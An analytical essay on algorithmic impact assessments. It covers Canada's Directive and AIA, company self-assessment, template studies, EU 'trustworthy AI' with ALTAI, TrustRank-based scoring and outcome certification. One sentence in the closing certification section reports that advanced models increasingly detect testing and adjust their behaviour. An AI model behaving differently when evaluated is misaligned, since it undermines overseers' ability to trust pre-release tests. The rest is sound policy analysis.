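The choice of *impacts* determines what the assessment measures and how much of it is acceptable. Besides the drift away from harms, Data & Society describes a bias that comes from comparing the project with a world without it. The developer can promise specific benefits while the alternative is uncertain, which makes it hard to argue for doing nothing. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* adds that weighing costs against benefits can excuse severe harm to a few people because many others gain a little.

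*Harms and redress* concerns what happens when people are hurt despite an assessment, which doesn't repair anything by itself. In US environmental law, a serious harm that the assessors failed to anticipate can be a sign that the assessment was inadequate, which gives the people affected grounds to sue. Opponents of the Dakota Access oil pipeline won a court finding of this kind. Without a legal route like this, people may have no way even to tell the assessors what they missed.

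Data & Society doesn't rank the ten components, but the forum probably matters most, because a forum with power can demand a better method or a longer list of impacts, while even an excellent method can't create a forum. The trigger matters almost as much, because even a powerful forum can't judge a system that nobody brings to it.

### Canada's regime on all ten

Canada's AIA is a fair test because the government has run it for years and publishes the results. It is based on the *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which is the staff of the cabinet committee that oversees federal spending and administration. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, treats the Directive as administrative policy, meaning rules the government sets for itself.

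The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists recourse on decisions among departments' duties. The government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that peer review is mandatory at impact level 2 and above.

| Component | What Canada provides | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Source of legitimacy | A Treasury Board policy that binds federal departments | It is a policy, not an act of Parliament |
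| Actors and forum | Departments answer to the Treasury Board, which must approve level 4 systems | Both belong to the executive, and most systems never need the Board's approval |
| Triggering event | A department plans to automate all or part of an administrative decision | A department can wrongly conclude that its system falls outside the rule |
| Time frame | Assessment at the design stage and before launch, then scheduled updates | The third review listed periodic review and the timing of publication as problems |
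| Public access | Final results on a public website | Readers see the answers but learn little about how officials reached them |
| Public consultation | No compulsory public comment period | Outsiders can object, but the department has no duty to reply |
| Method | A scored questionnaire | Closed questions can miss unfamiliar harms |
| Assessors | The department, with peer review from level 2 | The department's own answers set the level |
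| Impacts | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems | One total score combines very different effects |
| Harms and redress | People can challenge decisions about themselves | Winning a case doesn't necessarily change the system |

A department therefore answers mainly to the Treasury Board. For a level 4 system, the Board is a forum in Bovens's sense, because it can refuse to let the system operate. At lower levels the department has much more freedom, and its own answers to the questionnaire determine the level. A later section examines how the scoring works.

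People outside government can object in several ways, but none of them targets the assessment itself. If the fraud score were used in Canada, a claimant could challenge a late payment, and a claimants' group could go to a journalist or a member of parliament. For rules like Canada's, Data & Society identifies the forum as the democratic process and the courts, with publication giving people the material to apply pressure. This is slow, and an election is a poor way to object to a single questionnaire.

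The 2021 version of the Government of Canada's Directive has a section on consequences for a bad assessment. It leaves the choice of measures to the Treasury Board. This meets the requirement that consequences be possible, but the person harmed can't initiate them.

In an early case, Canada's Department of National Defence used AI in a hiring campaign meant to increase diversity, and decided that it didn't need to complete an assessment because the software didn't make the final decision about any candidate. The privacy commissioner concluded in 2021 that the department had skirted the rules, but the department had already been able to exempt itself when an assessment could have been most useful. OPM's 2026 advice to US departments relies on an argument about human review similar to the Canadian department's.

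Metcalf and colleagues report that early critics called the scored yes-or-no form a particularly shallow kind of accountability, because departments did not have to explain how their systems worked or which metrics they had used. That criticism is now partly out of date. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in April 2023 widened the Directive's scope and added measures on explanation, bias testing and peer review.

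### Can a weak forum grow stronger?

These amendments give some support to the more hopeful view that a weak regime is worth having because it creates records that a stronger one can use later. Selbst, in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), accepts that the profit motive and fear of liability will make it hard to get companies to consider social effects early. But policymakers can learn from the documentation what to regulate, even if compliance is patchy. Over time, companies may also come to see the work as normal, so regulators would have less need to force them to do it.

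*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* suggests another use for the records, as evidence in lawsuits after something goes wrong. Such records were missing in a case against YouTube, in which Black video creators accused the company of racial discrimination because its filters had restricted their videos. The creators cited complaints by Timnit Gebru, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, about biased filtering. The court said it couldn't tell whether YouTube, which Google's parent company owns, used the same tools. *A relationship and not a thing* attributes this to a lack of documentation. Records might not have won the case, since the creators also had to show intentional discrimination, but the court would have known which tools YouTube used.

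The best historical support comes from US environmental assessment, where lawsuits gradually expanded what agencies had to examine. But those agencies didn't start out as weak forums, since they could refuse permits and the law let the public take them to court. Opponents usually sue the agency that accepted the assessment rather than the company that wants to build, because suing the company requires proof of a more direct injury. They can argue that the assessors ignored an impact, measured it badly, or should have recommended a less harmful design.

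The main proposal of *A relationship and not a thing* adds the public to the actor and forum described by Bovens, because a forum that deals only with developers tends to adopt their priorities. The public has to be able to challenge the forum as well. The proposal includes a public right to review assessment documents and better access for researchers.

Privacy impact assessments are a harder test of the hopeful view. A 2002 law requires US federal agencies to publish them, so a forum has had plenty of time to develop. Yet in 2021 Data & Society still found no single forum with authority over what the agencies did, and described critics' complaints that the documents obscured more than they revealed. This is only one case, but it suggests that publishing records isn't enough to create a forum.

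US courts are also reluctant to enforce accountability. Plaintiffs in federal court must show an injury that is concrete and either actual or imminent, and the Supreme Court has ruled that a bare procedural violation isn't enough. Someone who might have been denied a job interview because of a biased algorithm may never learn that the employer used one. A law that requires impact assessments could help by giving people procedural rights over the documents, though they would still have to show such an injury to sue in federal court.

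EU data protection law instead gives people a right to information about automated decisions that affect them. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used this right in court to obtain data about their work. They didn't have to rely on the companies to publish an assessment or on the assessors to ask the right questions.

Canada's history is mixed evidence for the idea that experience strengthens a regime. The Directive provides for a review every two years, and the rules have become more demanding since the National Defence case, although the timing doesn't prove that the case caused the changes. In autumn 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) invited feedback on further modifications, and the government amended the Directive again in June 2025. But these reviews mostly add to departments' obligations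 to the Treasury Board, not to what outsiders can demand.

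## What happens when organisations assess themselves?

Most frameworks rely on the organisation that builds or uses a system to examine it candidly, for the practical reason that it knows more about the system than outsiders do. When a vendor builds a fraud score for a benefits agency, its engineers know which data they left out, which alternatives they tried and why they rejected them. The agency knows much less, and a regulator starts with almost nothing. But the vendor wants to sell the software and the agency wants the savings, so both have reasons to withhold some of what they know.

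### Why regulators need what companies know

In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst considers what would happen if the law required private companies to do impact assessments. Selbst sees two goals for such a law. The first is to get developers to think about social effects early, and the second is to have them record what they decided and why.

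One of Selbst's examples is hiring software. A computer can't recognise a good employee, so the developers have to choose something it can predict, such as sales figures, length of stay or performance reviews. Several of these choices are defensible, but they favour different groups of applicants. To win a discrimination case in the US, a rejected applicant must in practice show that the employer was at fault, for instance because it passed over a less discriminatory model. That depends on which models the employer tested and what the others would have cost. Nobody has to run those tests or record the results, so the applicant may lack the evidence that an impact assessment would create.

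A system's purpose can also change while people are building it. Selbst describes research by Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, who followed a data science team for six months at a company that supplies car dealers with leads, or potential customers who need financing. To keep more dealers as clients, the team set out to improve the quality of the leads. The goal then became matching each lead to the right dealer, and later predicting who could get financing. The credit data came in broad, overlapping ranges, so the team settled for predicting whether a person's credit score was above or below 500.

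None of these steps is sinister, but an outsider who saw only the finished software could not know how a plan to please car dealers had turned into a credit cut-off. Selbst thinks a good assessment should let a regulator reconstruct those steps.

### How a legal duty becomes paperwork

Since companies have the knowledge, the law has to leave them some discretion, and Selbst expects them to use it in ways that suit the business. In this process, called "legal managerialism", managers translate a legal duty into concerns their organisation already has, such as cost, efficiency and the risk of lawsuits. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that employers talk more about diversity than about discrimination because the business case for diversity is easier to make. Ari Waldman, who studies privacy law, found that companies take data security more seriously than their customers' privacy because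 security has a clearer effect on profits.

Edelman argues that vague laws lead to legal endogeneity, in which even judges come to accept a company's officers, policies and training courses as evidence of compliance. Selbst thinks the same will probably happen with impact assessments, even if no one acts in bad faith, because the law has to be somewhat vague and companies still have to make money.

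Suppose the benefits agency has to say on a form whether it has a process for monitoring unfair outcomes. It appoints a monitoring officer and truthfully answers yes, but honest claimants with irregular work still have a one in six chance of a delayed payment.

Selbst proposes that the law set some minimum outcomes and leave companies free to decide how to exceed them. A minimum standard for the fraud score might limit how much more often the software can wrongly delay one group than another. This would be fairly easy to check and hard to satisfy with a policy document. However, companies may then aim for the minimum and treat the regulator as an opponent, which would make them less likely to volunteer what they know.

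Fines for not filing an assessment don't solve this, since they only ensure that companies file something. Selbst also considers an incentive that the legal scholar Bradley Karkkainen identified in US environmental law. Developers can skip the expensive full impact statement if their project follows practices that regulators have accepted before, which gives them a reason to choose safer designs. The idea is promising for AI, but it only works once regulators know which practices are safe, and Selbst's main argument is that they don't know enough yet.

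### Why partial compliance might be enough

Selbst doubts that the law can make reluctant companies think about social effects early, but is more hopeful about the records that assessments produce. Each time a company ignores anti-discrimination law, somebody goes unprotected, but a law meant to inform regulators about an industry can work with less compliance, because companies that build similar systems run into similar problems. If 40 makers of hiring software describe their difficulties honestly, the forty-first will probably add little.

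Selbst also hopes that good practice will spread, because companies imitate respected rivals and professionals take their standards with them when they change jobs. Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton found that some companies do more than the law requires, such as pulp mills that spent significant sums on reducing bad smells. But when they studied trucking, they expected little of this in highly competitive industries, except from companies with large fleets and well-known names. Bad habits can spread in the same way. Waldman watched privacy professionals swap experiences and procedures at industry conferences, and thinks this tends to lower standards.

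The main weakness of the argument is that the companies that comply won't be a random sample. Those that answer candidly will tend to have less to hide, so regulators could collect many honest assessments and still learn little about the systems of careless companies, which need the most attention.

Someone also has to read the records. Selbst doesn't insist on publication, because secretive companies would probably resist it or write their assessments to reveal as little as possible. Reports to a regulator could be enough, but only if the regulator has the staff and expertise to learn from them.

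Selbst acknowledges that much of this is hope. Selbst describes impact assessments as probably second-best in the long run, and accepts that some technologies, such as facial recognition, may need stronger rules immediately. If legislators will act only once, Selbst concedes, using that chance on impact assessments might be a mistake.

### What a template makes people notice

Some companies introduced assessments before any law required them. Microsoft published its template in June 2022 and required an assessment for all its AI products. The template consists mostly of open questions, so the quality of an assessment depends heavily on who completes it.

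In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tried out Microsoft's template, Canada's AIA and a form from the US federal Chief Information Officers Council on 38 university students. The students were taking an AI ethics course and already knew some machine learning. In an 80-minute online class in March 2023, they worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives at an imaginary company that had developed a realistic video chatbot. Half the teams assessed a version that would conduct first job interviews, and the other half assessed a general-purpose version whose users could choose what kind of character to talk to.

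The students answered the same questions before and after filling in the form. Half of them changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for the product. On a five-point scale, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and their excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. Some named problems that nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses, and more students than before suggested ways to reduce the harm.

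The concerns students noticed also depended on which form they used. Five students who used Microsoft's template named stereotyping as a top concern afterwards, and nobody who used another form did. Several who used the US form were worried about children, and only that form had a question about them.

These are small changes in a small group, and Johnson and Heidari did no significance tests. No team discussed the chatbot without a form, so some of the extra concern may have come from talking about it for an hour. That explanation works less well for the results on stereotyping and children, because all the teams had a discussion. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that a form directs people's attention, so a team may overlook whatever the form leaves out. One student complained that Microsoft's template covered little beyond privacy and non-discrimination.

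The students had no jobs or sales to protect, so it was easy for them to be candid, but they still spotted ways to avoid giving useful answers. One pointed out that organisations filling in Canada's form must say whether certain procedures exist, but can decide for themselves what those procedures contain. Another, who wanted to understand the scoring, asked to go back through the questions and see which answers would have led to a lower score. The same feature would help a department that wanted lighter duties.

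For *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), researchers from Nokia Bell Labs interviewed two compliance experts and then revised a draft template with 14 AI practitioners and six compliance experts at a large technology company. They based it on the EU AI Act, a voluntary US framework for managing AI risks, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI.

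They tested the fifth version on a real app that monitors how employees behave in meetings, to improve those meetings. A researcher and a designer who had helped develop the app supplied the information. Two compliance experts checked the finished report and found no legal or factual inconsistencies.

Another eight practitioners and five compliance experts then compared this report with a simpler one. They judged the new report to be more complete and to cover a broader range of impacts. Its average ratings on four criteria ranged from 3.87 to 4.12 out of 5. It did worst on alignment with the EU AI Act, the only one of the three sources that is law.

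This shows that people who might use the template found it well organised. But a consistent report can still be limited by what two of the app's developers thought to mention. An employee uneasy about being monitored might have listed different risks. The ratings also don't show whether anyone changed the app because of the report.

### Why people who notice a problem may not report it

*Supporting Industry Computing Researchers* (Deng, Barocas and Vaughan, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what happens inside companies. It is based on interviews in the summer of 2023 with 25 researchers who had experience at 12 technology companies, most of them very large. Two of the interviewees had since moved to universities. Two of the authors worked at Microsoft Research and the third was an intern there, which probably helped them find people willing to talk.

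Many of the interviewees thought that their work affected society only once it became part of a product, and that the product team should deal with any harm. They had some reason to think so, because they often didn't know what would happen to their work. One said that non-disclosure agreements between teams in the same company could prevent a researcher from ever learning whether a product used their research. Researchers assessing their own work would therefore lack information about the product, while the product team might not know about the model's weaknesses. Another interviewee published a paper on the limitations of some AI models, then found that the product team had already built those models into new features to meet a quarterly goal.

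Others knew about a problem and kept quiet. A junior researcher working on face-swapping software had thought about how people, particularly those under 18, might misuse it, but didn't tell an enthusiastic manager for fear of being a "buzz killer". Another interviewee said that layoffs of AI ethics researchers had made colleagues less willing to tell their managers about possible harms. A better questionnaire wouldn't help much here, because these people could already identify the possible harms.

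Speaking up didn't always work either. One team put facial recognition into a tool for the company's own workers and disregarded the research group's guidelines. According to the interviewee, the team had an incentive to produce a prototype as fast as possible.

Some of the gaps were simple misunderstandings. All but two of the interviewees confused the effects of their research on society with narrower research ethics questions, such as protecting study participants. Two interviewees who could at first think only of deliberate misuse, such as making a bioweapon, identified accidental misuses after working through a draft template. So a template can help with ignorance, but it does much less about fear or lack of influence.

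Deng and colleagues developed their template over seven versions with the same researchers and 16 experts on impact assessment and responsible computing. They then gave it to 15 research interns at a large US technology company, who had a week to apply it to their current projects. The interns spent an average of 81 minutes on it and wrote between 147 and 1,312 words. Twelve agreed that it had convinced them, or convinced them further, that they should consider the negative effects of their work. One had assumed that a tool for blind people could do no harm, but then found unintended consequences and planned to change the design.

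All 15 said they would recommend the template to others, but only seven agreed that they would use it again themselves. Some found it too long to fill in voluntarily, and one intern would do so if the team were going to discuss the answers in a meeting. Similarly, an expert from industry said that assessments at their organisation improved drastically once researchers heard that their managers and some senior executives would read them. This is one person's impression, and the improved assessments may not have been more candid, since a junior researcher may be less frank with an executive than with a colleague. But it suggests that people put more work into an assessment when they expect somebody to read it.

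Most of these researchers worked in the US, and they were assessing research, which is further from the public than a finished product. A product team has more control over what it releases and is usually under more pressure to release it.

### What Canada's published assessments show

Selbst's argument is about companies, but the article notes that public agencies also reinterpret policies to fit their own mission. Outsiders have a chance to see this in Canada, because the directive from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to publish the final results of their assessments before a system goes into production.

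*AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), a report for the research group World Privacy Forum, found that departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, more than four years after all new systems had to comply. Nearly half covered systems at the immigration department.

Twenty-two is a small number for a national government, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody has published a count of the systems that needed an assessment. The directive covers only systems that help make administrative decisions. According to the Government of Canada, it applies to those that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. A department can also decide, as National Defence did, that the rules don't apply to its software.

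The government's register of its AI systems is another hint. According to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that tracks AI policy, officials compiled the first version from sources including published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to questions in parliament, so the assessments alone did not provide a full list. That doesn't prove that departments broke the rules, since some of the other systems may have nothing to do with administrative decisions.

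It is also hard to tell how late the assessments come. The Government of Canada's open data portal gives a release date for each record, such as January 2022 for a tool that sorts visa applications and April 2024 for an AI assistant meant to clear a backlog of pay cases. Readers could check whether a department met its deadline if each record also included the date the system went live.

More is known about the quality of the assessments, though much of the information comes from the officials in charge. Benoit Deshaies, who helps to oversee the process at the Treasury Board Secretariat, told Kaye that the assessments had improved over five years but were still uneven. In the early years IT departments often did them alone, and Deshaies suggested that technical staff may be ill-equipped to judge effects on human rights or handle legal concepts. His team offers advice and monthly meetings,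 but departments don't have to use them, so those that most need help may never ask for it.

Outsiders do use what departments publish. William Tao, an immigration lawyer and critic of the process, relies on the assessments as the main public source of information about the software that helps decide clients' cases. For a tool that sorts applications to a youth work programme, the immigration department also released its analysis of effects by gender and age, which Tao had never expected to see. Lawyers learned from it that travel history and country of origin affect how the tool categorises applicants. They had previously requested such documents with little success, and this disclosure depended on the department choosing to release more than usual.

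### From noticing a problem to changing a system

Johnson and Heidari questioned their students right after the exercise, Bogucka and colleagues collected opinions of a report, and Deng and colleagues gave their interns a week. None of these three studies, published between 2023 and 2025, followed a system through to its launch. They support the claim that a template can make people notice more. The nearest they come to showing a change in a system is the intern who planned to alter the tool for blind people.

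An impact assessment can be used to justify a project without fully examining its harms. Data & Society (2024) describes the environmental impact statement for the Trans-Alaska Pipeline, an early example under the 1970 US law that required such statements. It considered the ecological effects on people and wildlife but did not fully examine how the project would affect Inuit life, although Inuit leaders had raised the issue. Supporters then used the statement to justify building the pipeline.

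Data & Society's own researchers worry about giving approval to harmful AI systems in the same way. In January 2024 they noted that there were few public examples of completed assessments, and that to learn more they would need organisations to give them access. The organisations that agree are likely to be the more confident ones, which is similar to the problem with Selbst's regulators.

Canada's process could produce better evidence with little extra work. Departments fill in the questionnaire at the design stage and again before launch, so comparing the two versions would show what they changed in between. But they only have to publish the final results. A department that drops a project after the first round may never publish anything, even though that assessment could be the one that did the most good. The public record therefore can't show how often assessments stop a system, and the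 lack of visible cases doesn't mean it never happens.

Publishing the early version as well would help, though staff might become more guarded if they knew it would appear immediately. Departments could instead release it a year after launch, or when they cancel the project. They would also have to record the reason for any change between the two versions, since it might have come from a budget cut or a technical failure.

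## Can an assessment show that a system is trustworthy?

Organisations that assess their own AI systems often hope the result will persuade others to trust them. Canada created its assessment partly to gain public acceptance. The EU went further and made "trustworthy AI" an official goal, with a list of questions organisations can use to check their systems against it.

### How trustworthiness became official policy

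In June 2018 the European Commission set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) to advise it. Its 52 members included 24 business representatives, 17 academics and five people from civil society, according to Loi's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, a response published by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. In its first draft, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines* of December 2018, the group gave a commercial reason for taking ethics seriously, writing that an ethical approach would "generate user trust and facilitate broader uptake of AI".

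The final guidelines came out in April 2019, after more than 500 comments. According to the European Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical (it respects ethical principles and values) and robust, both technically and in its social environment. A system can meet one condition and fail another. For example, a fraud score could be legal and technically sound but still treat people unfairly in ways that no law forbids.

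The guidelines then set seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can make informed decisions, and somebody oversees the system.
- Technical robustness and safety: the system is secure, accurate and reliable, with a fallback plan.
- Privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls its quality and who can see it.
- Transparency: people can trace and understand what the system does, and know that they are dealing with AI.
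- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone.
- Societal and environmental well-being: it benefits people, including future generations, and is sustainable.
- Accountability: auditors can examine the system, and people it harms can get redress.

Trustworthiness then moved from guidelines into law. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) quotes a 2020 Commission white paper that called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI". The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act aimed both to promote the use of AI and to deal with its risks. Article 1 of the final Act still promotes the uptake of trustworthy AI, although *Beyond Trustworthy AI* points out that the Act sets no explicit goal for human trust.

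### From a requirement to a list of questions

The guidelines came with a trial list of questions. The expert group tested it in the second half of 2019, with 50 in-depth interviews and, as AI HLEG reports, more than 350 participants. The result was AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), which organisations use to assess themselves. It divides each requirement into two to four parts, with questions for each part. Under transparency, the questions are roughly these:

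- **Traceability:** Can you trace which data, and which model or rules, led to a decision? Do you keep checking the quality of what goes into the system and what comes out? Do you log its decisions?
- **Explainability:** Did you explain the system's decisions to users? Do you keep surveying users to find out whether they understand them?
- **Communication:** Do users of an interactive system, such as a chatbot, know that it is not a person? Have you told users about the purpose, criteria and limitations of its decisions, including its benefits, risks and error rates? Have you given them training material and disclaimers?

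These questions are useful for a team working on the invented fraud score. Without logs, for example, nobody could find out later why the software flagged a particular claimant. But both explainability questions are about users, here the benefits agency's staff, whereas ALTAI calls the people a decision affects "subjects". The introduction to the same part says that affected people should understand a decision, as far as possible, so that they can contest it, yet neither question covers this. A question under human agency does cover whether subjects know that an algorithm produced the decision. The agency could therefore answer every question well and still leave a claimant knowing only that software had something to do with a late payment.

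ALTAI also has no pass mark, and no rule for weighing a weak answer on privacy against a strong one on safety. Loi had already identified this problem in the draft guidelines. Keeping all the data behind every decision makes the decisions traceable but can threaten the privacy of the people in the data, and the draft had no procedure for settling such conflicts.

AI HLEG describes ALTAI's questions as a way to encourage "thoughtful reflection", and warns in a disclaimer that its members don't guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. A completed ALTAI is decent evidence that a team has thought about these issues, but weak evidence that the system deserves trust.

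### Trust without trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, commonly defined as the willingness to make yourself vulnerable to someone when you can't be sure what they intend. Trustworthiness means deserving that trust, and either can exist without the other.

Suppose the benefits agency runs a successful advertising campaign for the fraud score without changing the software. More claimants now trust the score, but it wrongly delays payments to as many people with irregular work as before. Some may be worse off, because people who assume the score is right are less likely to complain, so the agency is less likely to discover the software's mistakes. Laux and colleagues mention a similar danger, that people may accept discrimination by an AI system more readily than the same discrimination by a person.

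Making an institution more trustworthy doesn't necessarily raise trust either. Laux and colleagues note that when the UK required annual reports to Parliament on the use of animals in laboratories, the openness seems only to have increased public mistrust of scientists and drug companies. The reports weren't necessarily a mistake, since readers may have learned something they had good reason to dislike. People from groups that have suffered discrimination may also reasonably doubt credentials that satisfy other people.

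A good assessment would help people trust a system as much as it deserves, which will sometimes mean trusting it less. An opinion poll is therefore a poor test of whether an assessment has worked. Usage figures are an even worse test for public services, because claimants who distrust an agency's fraud score can't take their claim elsewhere.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think "trustworthy AI" is a confused term, because a machine can be reliable but not trustworthy. On most philosophical accounts, trust is reliance plus something else, such as a belief that the other party has goodwill towards you or recognises an obligation. The philosopher Annette Baier suggested in 1986 that the difference shows in how people react to failure. You may feel betrayed by a friend who forgets to collect you from hospital, but only annoyed with a car that won't start.

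Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes applied this distinction to technology in 2010. They argued that accounts of trust based on motives don't straightforwardly fit machines, and that accounts that leave motives out describe little more than a judgement of reliability. Mark Ryan reached a similar conclusion about AI in 2020. He argued that people rely on AI without trusting it, because it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does.

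One reply is to define trust more modestly. Loi suggests that a distinguishing mark of trust is the willingness to rely on someone without being able, or needing, to check what they do. An official who accepts the fraud score without opening the claimant's file trusts the software in this sense, even if the software lacks goodwill. This definition works for machines, but it makes trust look less attractive as a policy goal, since most people would want the official to open the file. It also fits poorly with the guidelines' emphasis on transparency, because people who trust a system have little reason to inspect it.

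Another reply is that people trust the organisations behind a machine. A claimant's trust in the fraud score may be trust in the agency, its staff or the laws that govern them. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust* makes a related point about certification. High-risk systems will carry the CE marking, the label used to declare conformity with EU rules, and regulators oversee the marking process. Someone who uses a marked system can therefore base their trust on more than the machine's past performance.

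Laux and colleagues leave the dispute open and allow for trust in technology because policymakers already talk that way. *Keep Trusting* finds no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy. For an impact assessment, it seems most useful to look at the organisations. The agency that uses a fraud score, unlike the score itself, can take responsibility for a mistake by correcting it, paying what it owes and warning other claimants. An assessment that covers only the software would not show whether the agency is likely to do this. Reliability wouldn't be enough in any case, because the software could consistently make the same mistake, such as wrongly flagging people with irregular work.

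### Who finds the risk acceptable?

Laux and colleagues argue that the AI Act treats a trustworthy system as one whose risks are acceptable. They analysed the Commission's 2021 proposal, which banned some uses of AI as posing "unacceptable" risks. It allowed high-risk systems onto the market after a conformity assessment, which examined whether they met the Act's requirements. Any remaining risks had to be "acceptable", and the final Act kept that test.

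Whether a risk is acceptable depends on who is judging it. Under the proposal, developers would mostly make that judgment, and for many high-risk systems they could choose between checking their own work and bringing in an outside auditor. The proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and public authorities, but none for the people a system makes decisions about.

In the fraud score example, the vendor could call the risk acceptable because the software delays fewer honest claimants than random checks do. The agency could agree, since it would catch four times as many frauds. An honest claimant with irregular work, whose chance of a delay rises fourfold, might well object. They could all accept the figures and still disagree about how much extra risk some people should bear so that others benefit. Knowing how to build software doesn't qualify anyone to settle that disagreement.

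Governments have misjudged whether their systems were trustworthy. Laux and colleagues cite a Dutch system that predicted welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods and a Danish one that profiled families to identify vulnerable children. Both systems drew widespread criticism and stopped operating.

Experts may be better placed to estimate how likely a harm is, because the public can misjudge the risks of an unfamiliar technology and developers know their systems better than a public authority does. But whether to impose that harm is a political question, and a developer who wants to sell the system has an interest in the answer. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023) reports that Laux and colleagues recommend a more participatory approach. The final Act requires some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights, which adds a second assessor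 but still doesn't give the judgement to the people who could be harmed.

Laux and colleagues also doubt that the Act can create trust by approving systems. Studies find that people who trust institutions tend to accept technological risks, but it is less clear which causes which. If trust comes first, people will have to trust the Act before its approvals can reassure them. They object more fundamentally to declaring a complex system trustworthy before it goes on the market, because they think an organisation has to maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability. The final Act partly meets this objection, because it will require monitoring of high-risk systems after launch.

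### What researchers measure

Researchers haven't agreed on how to measure trustworthiness either. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed papers published between 2018 and 2025 at two leading AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT. They found 235 full papers that used the word "trustworthiness" and kept the 43 that contributed to understanding it. They then sorted the values in each paper into intended values, which a system is supposed to serve, embodied values, which its designers built in, and realised values, which show up in its effects.

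Transparency was the most common intended value, named in 26 papers, followed by fairness (19), accountability (12), privacy (8), and security and human oversight (5 each). Most papers named more than one value.

Mehrotra and colleagues report a significant gap between intended and realised values. In one paper they reviewed, explanations meant to help people judge an AI system could give them an unjustified belief that it was trustworthy. In another, badly designed signs of trustworthiness could mislead users. The review gives examples of such gaps but doesn't count how often they occur, so it is good evidence that they can arise but not of how common they are in working systems.

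One reason is that few of the papers could have detected a gap. By the reviewers' count, 34 of the 43 didn't explicitly verify or validate their claims about trustworthiness. Of the nine that did, five used surveys, which mostly capture what people think of a system. Several studies measured trust by how often participants agreed with the AI's answer, so a persuasive system that is often wrong would score well.

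The review covers papers from two conferences, so it may not represent research elsewhere. Still, an organisation that wants to support its ALTAI answers with tested measures will find few in these papers.

### Trustworthiness as a score

Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, try to make self-assessment less subjective by calculating scores with two algorithms borrowed from web page ranking. PageRank gives a page a high score if many other high-scoring pages link to it. TrustRank starts with pages that people have picked as trustworthy, called seeds, and passes trust along the links from them.

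To apply this to AI, the researchers draw a network of ALTAI's requirements, their parts and the components of a system, with arrows for which elements rely on which. TrustRank then calculates each element's score in repeated rounds:

score = (1 − α) × S + α × (trust received through incoming links)

S is 1 for a seed and 0 for everything else. Each element divides its score equally among the elements it points to. α, typically 0.85 in PageRank, sets how much the links matter compared with the choice of seeds. After each round, the algorithm rescales the scores so they add to 1.

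The researchers tried this on two hypothetical networks, one for technical robustness and one for transparency. They suggest that a component with a high PageRank score and a low TrustRank score is important but poorly connected to anything trusted, so it should be monitored. Comparing the two scores could help assessors decide where to look first.

The method is much less convincing as a measurement of trustworthiness, because the result depends heavily on the seeds. In the transparency example, communication scores about 0.05 when three components are the seeds. If the assessor adds communication to the seeds, its score rises to 0.16, although nothing about the system has changed. The scores are also rescaled so that they always total 1, however good or bad the system is. They can rank the parts of one system, but they can't show whether the whole system is good enough or better than a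 competitor's.

Also, a link between web pages is often a sort of recommendation, but one software component may rely on another only because it has no alternative. The fraud score relies on the agency's old records however biased they are. The method therefore assumes that trustworthiness spreads through dependencies from parts already known to be trustworthy, but an assessment is supposed to find out which parts those are. Papademas and colleagues acknowledge that choosing seeds is subjective, that they lacked detailed data on real systems, and that a network of connections can't capture everything that matters about trustworthiness.

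### Certifying what happens after launch

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), issued by the Digital Trust Council, distinguishes responsible AI, which concerns an organisation's internal process, from trustworthy AI, which concerns outcomes that outsiders can verify. It proposes that independent bodies certify AI systems on evidence of those outcomes, including both benefits and harms.

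The argument for certification is partly economic. If buyers can't tell a careful company's product from a careless one's, they won't pay extra for care. A certificate would give customers and investors something to compare. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of 56 people who work in venture capital, in which 73% expected companies that handle AI more responsibly to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

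The paper compares ten instruments, including ISO/IEC 42001, the EU AI Act and Canada's AIA. It rates most of them as reasonably good at governance and risk management, but none requires evidence that a system benefits the communities it serves. Tests before release can't fill this gap, because they examine a model outside the setting where people will use it, and because advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour.

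Certificates would come in tiers, as in the LEED scheme for green buildings, so a system could start at a low tier and move up as the evidence improved. Papakonstantinou and colleagues hope that large buyers will demand certificates, which is how SOC 2, a voluntary standard for auditing data security, became nearly compulsory for many suppliers. Some legislators are also interested in independent checks. In June 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a law creating a pilot programme for organisations that verify whether AI systems meet goals set by the state.

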